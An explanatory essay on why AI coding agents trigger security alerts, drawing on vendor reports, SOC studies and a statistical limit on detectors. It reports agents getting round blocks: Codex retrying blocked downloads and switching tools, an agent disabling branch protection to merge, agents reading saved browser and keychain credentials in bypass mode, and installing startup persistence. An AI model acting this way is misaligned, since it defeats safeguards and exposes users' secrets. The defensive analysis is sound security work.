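# When a Persistent False Positive Signals a Design Flaw in an AI Deployment

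## Alerts, false positives and permissions

A false positive, in the everyday sense, is a security alert with no attack behind it. In organisations that run AI agents (language models that act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or calling online services), a false positive can keep recurring because the agent's ordinary work includes an action that is dangerous whoever performs it. Security staff usually adjust a recurring alert until it stops firing, but in this case that also hides any attacker who performs the same action. The alternative is to change what the agent can do.

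The security company Sophos describes one such alert in *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of activity on its customers' Windows computers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was using a browser tool from gstack, a free package of add-on skills. The tool started PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, which decrypted credentials saved in the user's browser. This triggered Creds_3b, a rule designed to block such decryption. Sophos judged the agent's behaviour "almost certainly benign" and the rule "right to fire".

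The agent had a reason for what it did. Tan (2026) presents *gstack* as a virtual engineering team, one member of which tests websites in a real browser. Many pages worth testing require a login, so gstack's *Setup Browser Cookies* gives the agent a procedure for using the user's own logins. The agent finds the browser tool and runs its import command, the user picks websites from a list, and the tool decrypts the cookies for those sites and loads them into the agent's browser. These cookies are small pieces of data that let a website recognise a browser that has already logged in, so a copy can often serve in place of a password.

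Thieves can steal the same cookies in the same way. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) explains that Chrome had relied on the Data Protection API, a Windows service that encrypts a user's secrets. The service protects them from other users of the computer but not from a malicious program running as the logged-in user. Infostealers, a type of malware that collects saved logins, exploit this gap. The PowerShell command in the gstack case called the same service.

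### From activity record to alert

Security software records which programs start, under which accounts and with what command lines, and which files they touch. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query, a pattern that the software checks against every incoming record. A matching record raises an alert, which joins a queue for an analyst to examine. Some products also block the action immediately.

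Their sample rule concerns certutil, a Windows program that an intruder can use to encode files before smuggling them out. It is written in Sigma, a common format for such rules, and contains three tests:

- P1: the program's file name ends in "certutil.exe".
- P2: the program's original name is "CertUtil.exe", which still matches if someone has renamed the file.
- P3: the command line contains "-encode".

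The rule fires when (P1 or P2) and P3 is true. The formula has no term for intent, and the rule includes a note that legitimate encoding will trigger it. Sigma rules of this kind evaluate each record independently, so identical records always get the same result.

An analyst who tires of the alert can add an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from firing in a specified circumstance. The formula becomes (P1 or P2) and P3 and not E, where E might be true whenever the company's backup program launched certutil. Records that satisfy E then no longer trigger the alert, no matter who produced them.

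### What an agent is able to do

An agent's permissions are what it is technically able to read, change, run or contact, regardless of its instructions. An agent told to leave a file alone still has permission to open it if nothing prevents it. The cookie skill in gstack lists only three tools, for running shell commands, reading files and asking the user a question. But a shell can start almost any program that the user's account can start, including PowerShell.

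Sandboxes and permission prompts are two common ways to restrict how an agent uses the account's permissions. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before the agent performs it, but doesn't remove the agent's permission. Many agents also offer a bypass mode that turns off the prompts, so the agent can act without a person's approval.

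Broad permissions matter more for an agent than for most programs because an agent reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, hoping to redirect it. If this works, the agent is hijacked and carries out the attacker's instructions with the same account, tools and permissions it had before.

### Three kinds of false positive

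Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people who worked in seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts. They found the term "false positive" to be "broad and vague". Their interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no real security event behind them, from benign triggers, which are true alarms that the organisation has a reason to ignore. For example, the software may correctly report a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system depends on it. This distinction helps to explain why Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem, although academic researchers assumed that analysts were overwhelmed by them.

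Microsoft builds a similar distinction into Sentinel, its product for managing alerts. An analyst who closes a case must choose a reason, and three of the choices are for cases without an attack.

| Reason for closing | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive, incorrect alert logic | The rule matched something its author did not mean it to match | A rule against password theft fires when someone searches a manual for the word "password" |
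| Benign positive, suspicious but expected | The rule matched correctly, and someone had authorised the activity | A tester whom the company hired tries to break into its network |
| False positive, incorrect data | The rule was sound, but the records it read were wrong | A faulty log attributes one computer's activity to another |

Strictly, a false positive is an alert whose rule matched something it wasn't meant to detect. Everyday usage is looser. Microsoft's guidance on handling false positives, for example, includes those that arise "even in a correctly built analytics rule", such as alerts about a security scan that the organisation ran on purpose. Benign positive, also called benign trigger, is the better name for those alerts.

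The names matter because they point to different repairs. If the data is bad, the source of the records needs fixing. For other false positives, Elastic's *Tune detection rules*, a guide from another maker of security software, recommends rewriting a rule if it catches behaviour that is normal in any organisation, and adding an exception if the rule is correct but fires on "known-safe activity" in one organisation. The gstack alert does not fit either recommendation well. The rule worked as intended, and although the user may well have authorised the import, that would not make decrypting saved logins safe.

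### How common benign positives are

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed count. It covers 115.6 million alerts from the network monitor of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which had a nine-person security team. Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 24,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022, after the centre had refined its rules and begun blocking some hostile addresses automatically. Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers sort the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

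| Cause | Share of alerts | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% | 7.06 million |
| Attack attempts that failed | 27% | 3.95 million |
| Cause unknown | 24% | 3.42 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

The 0.01% share is a poor guide to how many alerts an attack usually sets off, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts that accompanied successful attacks came from a single break-in through a misconfigured database. The share of benign triggers includes 2.55 million alerts that mostly concerned failures in the monitor's own logging. These hardly fit the definition of a correct match on authorised activity, and without them the share drops to about 31%. But Yang and colleagues counted an alert as benign only on clear evidence, so some of the quarter classed as unknown were probably benign triggers too.

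The centre is also a special case because it runs an unusually open network for outside researchers. Its data cover only network traffic, whereas the gstack alert arose on a user's own computer. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) covers a wider sample of incidents, or groups of related alerts, graded by analysts at Microsoft's customers in 12 regions. The analysts marked 46% as benign positives, 35% as false positives and 19% as real threats.

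That is close to the Illinois figure, though the agreement may be partly luck. The share of benign positives ranged from 28% in one region to 70% in another, and Freitas and Gharib point out that analysts have no standard definition of the category and apply it inconsistently even within one centre. They also kept at most 1,000 examples of each combination of detectors and grade, which reduces the weight of the alerts that recur most. Still, benign positives made up between a third and a half of what analysts saw in two quite different datasets. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) again lists the overwhelming number of false alarms among the difficulties of the job.

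### When the alert points to the deployment

A benign positive does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the system that set it off. The claim that a persistent false positive signals a design flaw holds only under four conditions:

1. The rule matches what its author wrote it to match.
2. The action is dangerous whoever performs it.
3. The action belongs to the system's normal work.
4. Nothing the monitor records separates the normal case from an attack.

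If any of these conditions fails, the claim fails for that alert, and an ordinary repair is usually enough. Most of the benign triggers at the Illinois centre fail at least one condition. The largest group, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside firms that tested and audited the centre's defences. Their scans were not part of the network's normal work, and an exclusion limited to the testers' known addresses and the period of the test would deal with them. According to Microsoft, Sentinel's automatic exceptions expire after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a longer period. Another 1.4 million alerts came from a rule meant to find compromised machines, which fired because the centre hosted websites for partner institutions. Hosting a partner's website is not dangerous in itself, so the second condition fails.

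About 40,000 alerts in the Illinois data come closest to indicating a design flaw. They were for weak keys, weak ciphers and outdated versions of an encryption protocol, mostly on old systems. The weaknesses were real, but the centre left them in place because it found the systems hard to change or the alerts safe to ignore. These alerts made up well under 1% of the benign triggers. Benign positives are common, but those that expose a bad design may be a small minority, at least in a network without AI agents.

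The gstack alert fits the four conditions better. PowerShell did decrypt browser credentials, so the rule detected what it was meant to detect. Sophos puts the action among those that are "genuinely suspicious regardless of who initiated it". That is reasonable, because anyone who obtains a decrypted login can use it. The third condition holds for a team that imports cookies every week to test pages behind a login, but not for a developer who tried the feature once.

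The fourth condition is the hardest to settle. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observe that a more precise rule is often impossible because the record contains nothing that distinguishes the two cases. In the gstack case, the record did include the chain of programs that led from Claude Code through the browser tool to PowerShell. An infostealer running on its own would leave a different chain, but a hijacked agent using the same tool could leave the same one. If it did, no change to the rule could silence the alert for the harmless import and keep it for the theft. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on which attack the defender is trying to detect.

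A design change can sometimes make malicious behavior distinguishable from legitimate behavior again. In Chrome 127 for Windows, Google began tying encrypted cookies to the program that stored them. A service with system privileges checks which program is requesting access and refuses any other. Malware must now gain system privileges itself or inject code into Chrome. This restriction makes theft easier to spot, because legitimate software should do neither just to read a cookie.

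Such restrictions follow the principle of least privilege. Its classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they added that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. An agent that tests one website needs a login to that website, not the ability to decrypt every login its user has saved.

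A permission can suit a skill's purpose and still come bundled with capabilities the skill doesn't need. Socket's *setup-browser-cookies* (2026), an automated audit of the gstack skill, rated the cookie import "purpose-aligned" but the skill as a whole "over-scoped". The surrounding framework adds usage reporting, optional remote synchronisation, edits to project files and git commits, all unrelated to importing cookies.

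Least privilege is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. Another, which is relevant to exclusions, is to start from no access and list what to permit, rather than start from full access and list what to forbid. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. An exclusion that is too wide is also easy to miss, because its only symptom is the absence of an alert. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of the principles as an absolute rule. They described a violation as "a symptom of potential trouble", which the designer should review to make sure that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

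## What security software records when coding agents do ordinary work

A coding agent causes far more activity on a computer than its user sees. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) traces the system calls of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. In all three agents, the language model chooses a command, the agent starts a temporary shell to run it, and the result goes back to the model. In one session this loop ran five times in ten seconds. The user saw a single reply, while the operating system registered 64 program launches and several outgoing connections.

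A detection rule can match any of those events. With conventional software, a security team can often learn what a program normally does and treat anything else as suspicious. Hernández and Lo Prete, of the security company Sysdig, argue that this is hard with an agent because its behaviour depends on a prompt that changes with every task. In this respect an agent is more like a person using a computer than like an ordinary program.

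### One week of Windows data

The Sophos analysis that described the gstack alert covers rules that fired over seven days in June 2026 on programs an AI agent had started, directly or through other programs. Sophos grouped these rules by the stages of an attack in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also separated blocking rules, which stop an action, from silent rules, which only record it.

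| Stage of attack | Attacker's aim | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Steal passwords, cookies and other secrets | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution | Run code on the machine | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | Avoid detection | Under 5% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Communicate with a machine after breaking in | Under 5% | 34.0% |

The silent rules respond to weaker signs. Agents make network calls, start other programs and write command lines in ways that attackers also do, which explains the large shares for evasion and for command and control. Another 4.1% of the blocking hits came from a feature that stops programs with a poor or unknown reputation, though none of the programs it stopped appeared malicious. Newly built software would have no reputation yet, so some of these hits are expected on developers' machines.

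Sophos counted unique machines, so a computer where a rule fired 500 times had the same weight as one where it fired once. This keeps a few busy machines from dominating the result, but it doesn't show how often an alert recurs on the same machine, and that recurrence is what makes a false positive persistent.

Sophos calls its analysis a "first-pass, short signal dump". It does not say how many of its customers' machines ran agents that week, so the share that triggered a rule is unknown, and it does not compare one agent with another. The sample may also be small. The four rules behind the credential-access hits had shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, exactly what 20, 17, 6 and 4 machines would produce, though larger numbers would also fit. A single week of data also cannot demonstrate the clear trend Sophos sees towards harmless agents triggering rules that once fired almost only on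 attacks.

### The actions behind the alerts

The gstack cookie import triggered Creds_3b, the most common of the four credential rules. The browser tool in gstack called PowerShell through Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript. PowerShell decrypted a value for Node.js and returned it. Nothing in the command limited what Node.js did with the decrypted value, so the step is risky whoever runs it. A skill that used a separate test login would not need this step.

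In another case, Claude Code ran a series of commands that shut down the user's browser, then started a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. A running browser can lock the files that hold its logins, which may be why the agent closed it first. The script's name, decrypt_wp_pass.py, suggests a search for one password, perhaps for a WordPress site. The agent also ran cmdkey, a Windows program that lists accounts with saved credentials but doesn't show the passwords.

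Two other rules, Creds_6a and Creds_2d, flagged this kind of credential access by Python programs. Sophos says the cmdkey command alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call, but does not say whether the activity was harmless. Claude Code was running in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. Reading stored credentials would have been just as risky with the prompts on, but the user would have had a chance to refuse.

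In the longest example, Codex tried to download the Python installer with certutil, which can fetch files as well as encode them.

- **06:47:35:** Codex runs certutil, and the rule Lateral_1b blocks it.
- **06:47:36:** Codex runs certutil again with a different destination for the file. The same rule blocks it.
- **06:57:44:** Codex tries several more variations of the command, all without success.
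- **06:57:47:** Codex switches to bitsadmin, another Windows program that can download files, and the rule Exec_5a blocks that too.

Both rules target intruders who fetch malware with tools that come with Windows. According to Sophos, changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. Sophos counts the behaviour as suspicious regardless of who is responsible. The case for doing so is weaker here than for stolen logins, because the danger of a download depends on the file, and the command line showed that this one came from Python's official website.

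The agent's persistence is more troubling than the download because an agent that treats a security block as a fault to work around may do the same when the block matters. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project whose protection rules forbade it. The agent turned the rules off, merged the change and turned them back on.

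In security, persistence also means an attacker's ability to stay on a machine after a restart. To prevent this, the rule Persist_2a blocks programs other than trusted installers that write to the Windows startup folder, where anything saved runs when the user logs in. Cursor, another coding agent, triggered the rule when it used PowerShell to place a script there. The script's name referred to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose. This action is also risky whoever performs it, because the script would keep running long after the agent had finished its task.

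The old obfuscation rule, Exec_16a, is different because it detects a style of text formatting that is harmless in itself. Sophos wrote the rule more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell commands that used this formatting to disguise their content. The formatting was only ever a clue that someone had something to hide, and agents now write commands in a similar style for benign reasons. Sophos has already tightened the rule to reduce these false positives, and it does not list the formatting among the behaviours that remain suspicious when an agent is responsible.

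Sophos likewise says that some rules will need tuning to allow for known agents, while others should keep firing because the activity is risky whether a person or an agent starts it. It adds that customers must decide what an agent may do on a computer. The Hacker News, reporting on the study, suggests that a rule about downloads or odd formatting could take account of the agent that started the command, the folder it was working in or the reputation of the download site. It recommends keeping rules about credentials strict and notes that administrators can disable bypass mode centrally if that mode is causing the noise.

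### One Mac in July 2026

The Sophos examples are mostly short episodes. Elastic reconstructed a longer sequence of events on one developer's Mac. Each step was familiar, but the combination was hard to explain.

The machine had been setting off alerts for days. On 20 July, Elastic's software classified VPN software on it as malicious, a label that Elastic says can be noise for commercial VPN programs. A Python script contacted an analytics service on 21 July, and alerts about programs that AI tools had started spiked on 22 July. The main events came on 23 July, in Claude Code sessions with options that let the agent skip permission prompts.

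The first was a login over a public tunnel. A tunnel service gives a program on a private computer a public web address. A shell under Claude Code repeatedly requested the login page at one of these addresses until the page responded. It then submitted a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending figures. The password was part of the command, so anyone who could read the machine's process records could read it.

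The session also exposed a local service to the internet by starting cloudflared, a program that opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare. Cloudflare then publishes a web address and relays visitors to the service through that connection. A firewall that rejects incoming connections does not prevent this, because the connection begins inside the network.

Finally, the session installed several LaunchAgents, which are settings files that tell macOS to start programs automatically. One ran a "watchdog" every 60 seconds, and the session checked that the public login page still responded. The others had names that referred to a server and various tunnels. A shell disappears when its session ends, but these files would have kept the tunnel available after a logout or restart.

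Elastic could not decide between two readings:

- **A developer's own dashboard.** The user had built a small application to track advertising costs and asked Claude Code to put it online, test the login and keep it running. The requests for figures on spending and ads fit this reading, as do the names of the LaunchAgents.
- **Something more serious.** Someone was using the agent to gain lasting access to a service on the laptop. The agent sent a password to an anonymous tunnel address, and its repeated requests resembled malware contacting its controller. Some status messages were in Russian, although this is weak evidence, since many developers write Russian.

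The reputation of the web addresses did not show whether the activity was malicious, because developers and attackers use the same free tunnel services. The instructions the user had typed to Claude Code might have shown this. Either way, the laptop had a problem. A private application was reachable from the internet, its password was in the process records, and the tunnel was set to restart itself. Elastic therefore recommends treating such a case as high severity even when it looks like a developer's improvised setup.

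It found three shorter cases on other machines:

- **Variant A:** Claude Code used Python and osascript, a macOS scripting tool, to write JavaScript into a temporary folder and run it repeatedly. Attackers also stage code through trusted system programs in this way.
- **Variant B:** Cursor tried to extract decrypted secrets from the keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and to filter them for access to Linear, a project-management service, and other connected tools. Elastic's software blocked the attempt.
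- **Variant C:** Claude Code, in bypass mode, downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. It tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files and to give the program a new signature. It also tested whether it could use a shell startup file to run code later.

Some alarming commands have an ordinary explanation. On the first Mac, one command read a login token from the keychain and printed it as plain text. The token was Claude Code's own, and the program is documented to read it this way.

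Elastic's main advice is to keep alerts active for serious outcomes such as exposed passwords, tunnels and automatic startup, and not to close them automatically because a trusted agent was involved. Alerts that only show that an agent started another program are useful as background until one of those outcomes appears. Analysts should find out early what kind of service a web address belongs to and reconstruct the whole session rather than judge one event. If the evidence supports two explanations, they should record both.

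### Larger counts from other companies

The broadest figures come from *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), an August study of alerts at customers of the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. The monthly number of these alerts grew almost eightfold between February and June. Fishbein sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share | Definition | Example |
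|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | Legitimate activity that triggered a rule older than AI agents | The installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off a ransomware rule |
| Security risk | 5.8% | A real exposure, but no break-in | An agent copied every secret in a Mac's keychain into a temporary file to read one token |
| Real attack | 0.02% | A confirmed break-in or an attacker's operation | A phishing email posed as an invitation from OpenAI |

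The last group contains about 15 alerts, and none of them involved a break-in through an organisation's own agent. The real attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies. Over a longer period, from July 2025 to June 2026, Sophos staff tagged 86 customer cases for AI involvement, and a review confirmed only 34 as hostile activity involving AI. These are investigated cases rather than alerts, so the two sets of figures do not give comparable rates.

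Fishbein's category of noise is wider than a strict definition of false positives. It includes alerts about an agent running mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, if the agent was helping a developer with legitimate work. When the agent did run the tool, the alert was a benign positive, and the organisation might still want to ask why the agent was able to run it. The 5.8% may therefore understate how many alerts point to a problem with the deployment. Faulty rules clearly caused much of the noise, though. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. It flagged the use of a Windows program for unpacking files as a sign that an intruder was moving tools between machines, when a coding agent was only setting up a shell.

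The main risk in the middle group was bypass mode. Fishbein found that every sampled use was legitimate developer work, but that the mode left the agent free to run any malicious code it encountered. The group also included a coding tool that opened a public tunnel with the user's own account, much like the one on Elastic's Mac. Fishbein judged that the tunnel was opened without harmful intent but still created real exposure.

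The first recommendation from Intezer's Fishbein is to tune the old rules that produce the most noise, whereas Elastic's is to keep serious alerts prominent. The two are compatible as long as the tuning is limited to installers and routine shell commands, since both companies want security teams to notice tunnels and exposed secrets. It is harder to decide how many alerts to close without human review. Intezer's platform automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and sent 5.4% to an analyst. Fishbein also suggests running agents in isolated environments, partly so that analysts can tell an agent's actions from the user's. Behaviour alone is a poor way to tell them apart. In a small test reported in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), two rules based only on behaviour flagged every ordinary program that imitated an agent's pattern of activity.

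Pluto Security examined conversations with AI tools rather than alerts from the computers they ran on. Zorz reports that Pluto rated 74,037 findings from September and October 2026 as medium risk or higher. In 55% of them, an agent had used a tool it had legitimate access to in a way that endangered data or systems. Prompt injections that hijacked an agent's goal made up less than 1%. Pluto has not confirmed its findings as attacks, and a successful injection may be harder to recognise than a deleted folder, so the figure for injections is less certain than the figure for tool misuse.

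Pluto also gives a rate per session, which the Sophos data lack. Its automated ratings put 10.2% of September's code-writing sessions at medium risk or higher, compared with 3.2% of sessions that produced other things, such as documents. These ratings are not security alerts, so they do not show how often an agent would trigger a rule like Creds_3b. In 94% of the organisations that used agents heavily, at least one session ran with permission prompts off. This is a weak measure of how common bypass mode is, because one session among thousands is enough for an organisation to count.

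Harmless agent activity can also occur on the same computer as a real attack. *Codex Red*, from the security company Huntress, describes a Linux computer whose owner was using Codex to build two web applications. On 19 March 2026 the owner complained to Codex about loud fans. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which quietened them, but the cause was a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for attackers. The owner then installed Huntress' software, which raised alerts about commands from both Codex and the attackers.

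One of the Codex commands only checked whether a web application on the same machine was responding. Codex wrote the check as a long single line that discarded some of its output, a style attackers also favour. An intruder might also run the same check to find out which services a computer offers. Meanwhile, at least two groups of attackers were active on the machine, and one script sent out 15 categories of sensitive data, including login keys and cloud credentials. An analyst who dismissed all the alerts as agent noise would have missed the theft.

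To separate the two, Huntress read the owner's conversations with Codex and matched their times against the recorded commands, which it calls necessary but time-consuming work. Standard security software does not collect those conversations. *ADR* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for AI agents, points out that such software records that an agent wrote a file but not the prompt or reasoning behind it, and concludes that the software cannot distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. That conclusion is too broad, because a file name or web address is sometimes enough to tell them apart, as it was with the Python installer. But on Elastic's Mac, the addresses and commands fitted both explanations.

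## Why adjusting an alert cannot separate identical behaviour

When the same records fit both an innocent explanation and a hostile one, a security team can still raise the alert's threshold, add an exclusion or replace the alert rule with a machine-learning model. Each adjustment changes which records are flagged, but there is a statistical limit on how well any such choice can separate hostile activity from innocent activity.

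### The limit on any detector

For one kind of action, such as reading saved browser credentials, let x be a record of everything the detector can observe about one instance. Let P(x) be the share of legitimate reads that produce record x, and Q(x) the share of hostile reads that produce it. P and Q are probability distributions, so each sums to 1. The detector has to classify each read as legitimate or hostile from x alone.

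The detector can flag every record x whose likelihood ratio, Q(x) / P(x), exceeds a chosen threshold. A ratio of 7 means that a hostile read is seven times as likely as a legitimate one to leave that record. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed attacks.

Here is a small case with invented figures, in which the record has only one field:

| Program that requested the credentials | Share of legitimate reads (P) | Share of hostile reads (Q) | Likelihood ratio |
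|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's browser tool | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Any other program | 10% | 70% | 7 |

With a threshold of 1, the detector flags only the second row. Its false-positive rate is 10% and its miss rate is 30%, for a total of 40%. No detector that reads only this field can achieve a lower total. The proof uses d(x), the probability that a detector flags record x. For an ordinary rule, d(x) is always 0 or 1.

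1. The false-positive rate is the sum of P(x) × d(x) over all records.
2. The miss rate is 1 minus the sum of Q(x) × d(x).
3. Added together, they equal 1 minus the sum of [Q(x) − P(x)] × d(x).

The total is smallest when the detector flags every record for which Q(x) is larger than P(x), and no others. That is the likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1. The sum in step 3 then equals the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, a set of lecture notes, define this distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of records. The result is:

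**false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV**

In the table, the largest gap is 70% − 10% = 60%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40%.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove the inequality for any detector, whatever it reads. They study personal assistants that must decide whether a new statement about the user reflects a real change of preference or comes from an attacker. They note that the best rule depends on Q, which a defender may not know, so a real detector can do worse than the limit. Since the detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate, the inequality also means that the detection rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate plus TV.

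If P and Q are identical, TV is 0, and the detector cannot catch a larger share of attacks than the share of normal work it flags. Catching 90% of hostile reads then means flagging at least 90% of legitimate ones. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed in 2000 that flagging reads at random would do just as well. The derivation does not depend on how the detector works, so a larger model that reads the same record faces the same limit. The limit also applies after adding an exclusion, which only sets d(x) to 0 for some records.

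The invented table understates the defender's difficulty, because most of its hostile reads come from other programs. A hijacked agent would use the same browser tool as a legitimate import. Every read by that tool falls in the first row, so the field cannot distinguish the agent's hostile reads from legitimate ones.

### A measured case

Leong (2026) measured a similar problem in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. An attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent later looks it up and emails information to the attacker. The agent's tool-call log shows a memory lookup followed by an email, the same sequence an agent leaves when it looks up a deadline and emails its own team.

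Leong trained a detector that caught 98% of the successful attacks, then ran it on harmless sessions, including 4,160 from a planned test of 13 models. It flagged every harmless session in which a lookup came before an email, and none of the others. It therefore flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which the lookup was optional and 57.6% of those in which it was mandatory. Removing the lookup from the detector's features raised the overall false positive rate to 73.7%.

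The false-positive rate also depended heavily on which model ran the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models tended to consult memory before writing, and the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their harmless sessions. GPT-4o and several other OpenAI models wrote without looking anything up, and the detector flagged none of their harmless sessions. This behaviour also depended on the tools available. When GPT-4.1 had a search tool instead of a lookup by exact name, it searched before sending in 82.5% of harmless sessions. A rule that raises few false alarms can therefore start raising many after a change of model or tool, even if the rule and the attackers stay the same. Leong tested one type of detector at one threshold, so the exact rates would not carry over to others, but any detector that reads only the order of these actions would face the same overlap.

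### Rare attacks are a different problem

Security teams have long known that most alerts are also false because intrusions are rare. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 is hostile. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, the figure falls to 58%. If the records are grouped into events of ten and the detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 events, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so at most about 2% are real.

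This is the base-rate problem. Its relation to identical behaviour is easiest to see in odds:

**hostile alerts : harmless alerts = (hostile actions : harmless actions) × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)**

The first factor is the base rate, and the second is what the detector contributes. In Axelsson's example, the base rate is 1 to 50,000 and the detector's factor is 100,000, which gives two real alarms for every false one. If attacks are rare, a better detector can compensate by raising its factor. Axelsson found that a few detectors of the time came close to the required accuracy in tests, though it was unclear how well those results would hold elsewhere.

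If the behaviour is identical, the second factor is always 1. The alerts then contain the same mix of hostile and harmless actions as the activity itself, and improving the detector cannot change that. The problem remains even when attacks are common. If half of all credential reads were hostile, half of the alerts would be too, but the detector would still be no better than chance at choosing which reads to flag.

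A count of alerts cannot show whether a team's problem is scarce attacks, weak rules or both. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on sorting alerts, calls the base rate a primary driver of alert fatigue. It cites a finding that successful attacks accounted for about 0.01% of alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre. But that figure is a share of alerts, not of all activity, so it depends on both how rare attacks are and how well the rules detect them.

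The two problems can also occur together. If 1% of sessions contained attacks, only 3.85% of alerts would be real at Leong's lowest false-positive rate, 24.7%. If the detector flagged 1% of harmless sessions instead, about half of its alerts would be real.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A company's agents read saved credentials 20,000 times a day for legitimate work. Attackers who have hijacked some of the agents read them 20 times a day, and the two kinds of read leave identical records. A rule raises an alert on every read but blocks none. The company considers three changes:

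- **An ordinary filter** drops 90% of the alerts. Because the records are identical, it drops 90% of both kinds.
- **An ideal filter** drops 99.9% of the alerts on legitimate reads and only 10% of those on hostile ones.
- **Removing the access** stops agents from reading saved credentials. Legitimate attempts fall to 5 a day, perhaps from old scripts that nobody has updated.

| | Alerts on legitimate reads | Alerts on hostile reads | Hostile share of alerts | Hostile reads that succeed |
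|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Ordinary filter | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Ideal filter | 20 | 18 | 47% | 20 |
| Access removed | 5 | 20 | 80% | 0 |

The ordinary filter cuts the queue from 20,020 alerts to 2,002, but it also cuts the number of hostile reads analysts receive from 20 to 2, so each remaining alert is no more likely to be hostile than before. If the filter dropped 99% of alerts, about 200 would remain each day, and a hostile one would appear about once every five days.

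No filter can remove only the false alerts here, because the records of hostile and legitimate reads are identical. Removing the access works even without a difference between the records. It leaves the detector unchanged but changes the first factor in the odds, from one hostile read per 1,000 legitimate ones to four hostile attempts for each legitimate one. It also blocks the hostile reads, so the credentials stay safe even if nobody looks at the alerts.

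The 80% figure assumes that attackers keep trying at the same rate. If they cut back to one attempt a day, only 17% of the alerts would be hostile. The company would still be safer than before, because the hostile share measures how useful the alerts are, not how many attacks succeed. Two other assumptions matter more. The agents must have another way to do their work, such as using test accounts, and that way must carry less risk. The table leaves out what the change would cost. If the agents fetched the same logins from another store, hijacked agents could too.

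### When more context helps

One objection is that the records might not have to be identical. P and Q describe what the software records, not the actions themselves, and the software could also record the user's instruction, the destination of the data, or the program that started the action.

The mathematics partly supports this objection. Hossain and colleagues prove that extra information never raises the lowest total error a detector can achieve. It lowers that error only if it separates records that used to look alike, so that some now look like attacks and others look harmless. A field that makes all of them look slightly more suspicious doesn't lower the error, because the best decision for each record stays the same.

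Suppose the company in the worked example starts to record users' instructions and finds that 95% of legitimate reads follow an instruction that calls for a login, compared with 5% of hostile ones. TV rises from 0 to 0.9. A rule that flags only reads without such an instruction produces 1,000 alerts on legitimate reads and 19 on hostile ones. The hostile share of alerts is now 1.9%, about 19 times as high as before. The two kinds of read no longer look identical, but analysts still face more than 50 false alerts for each real one because legitimate reads far outnumber hostile ones (the base-rate problem).

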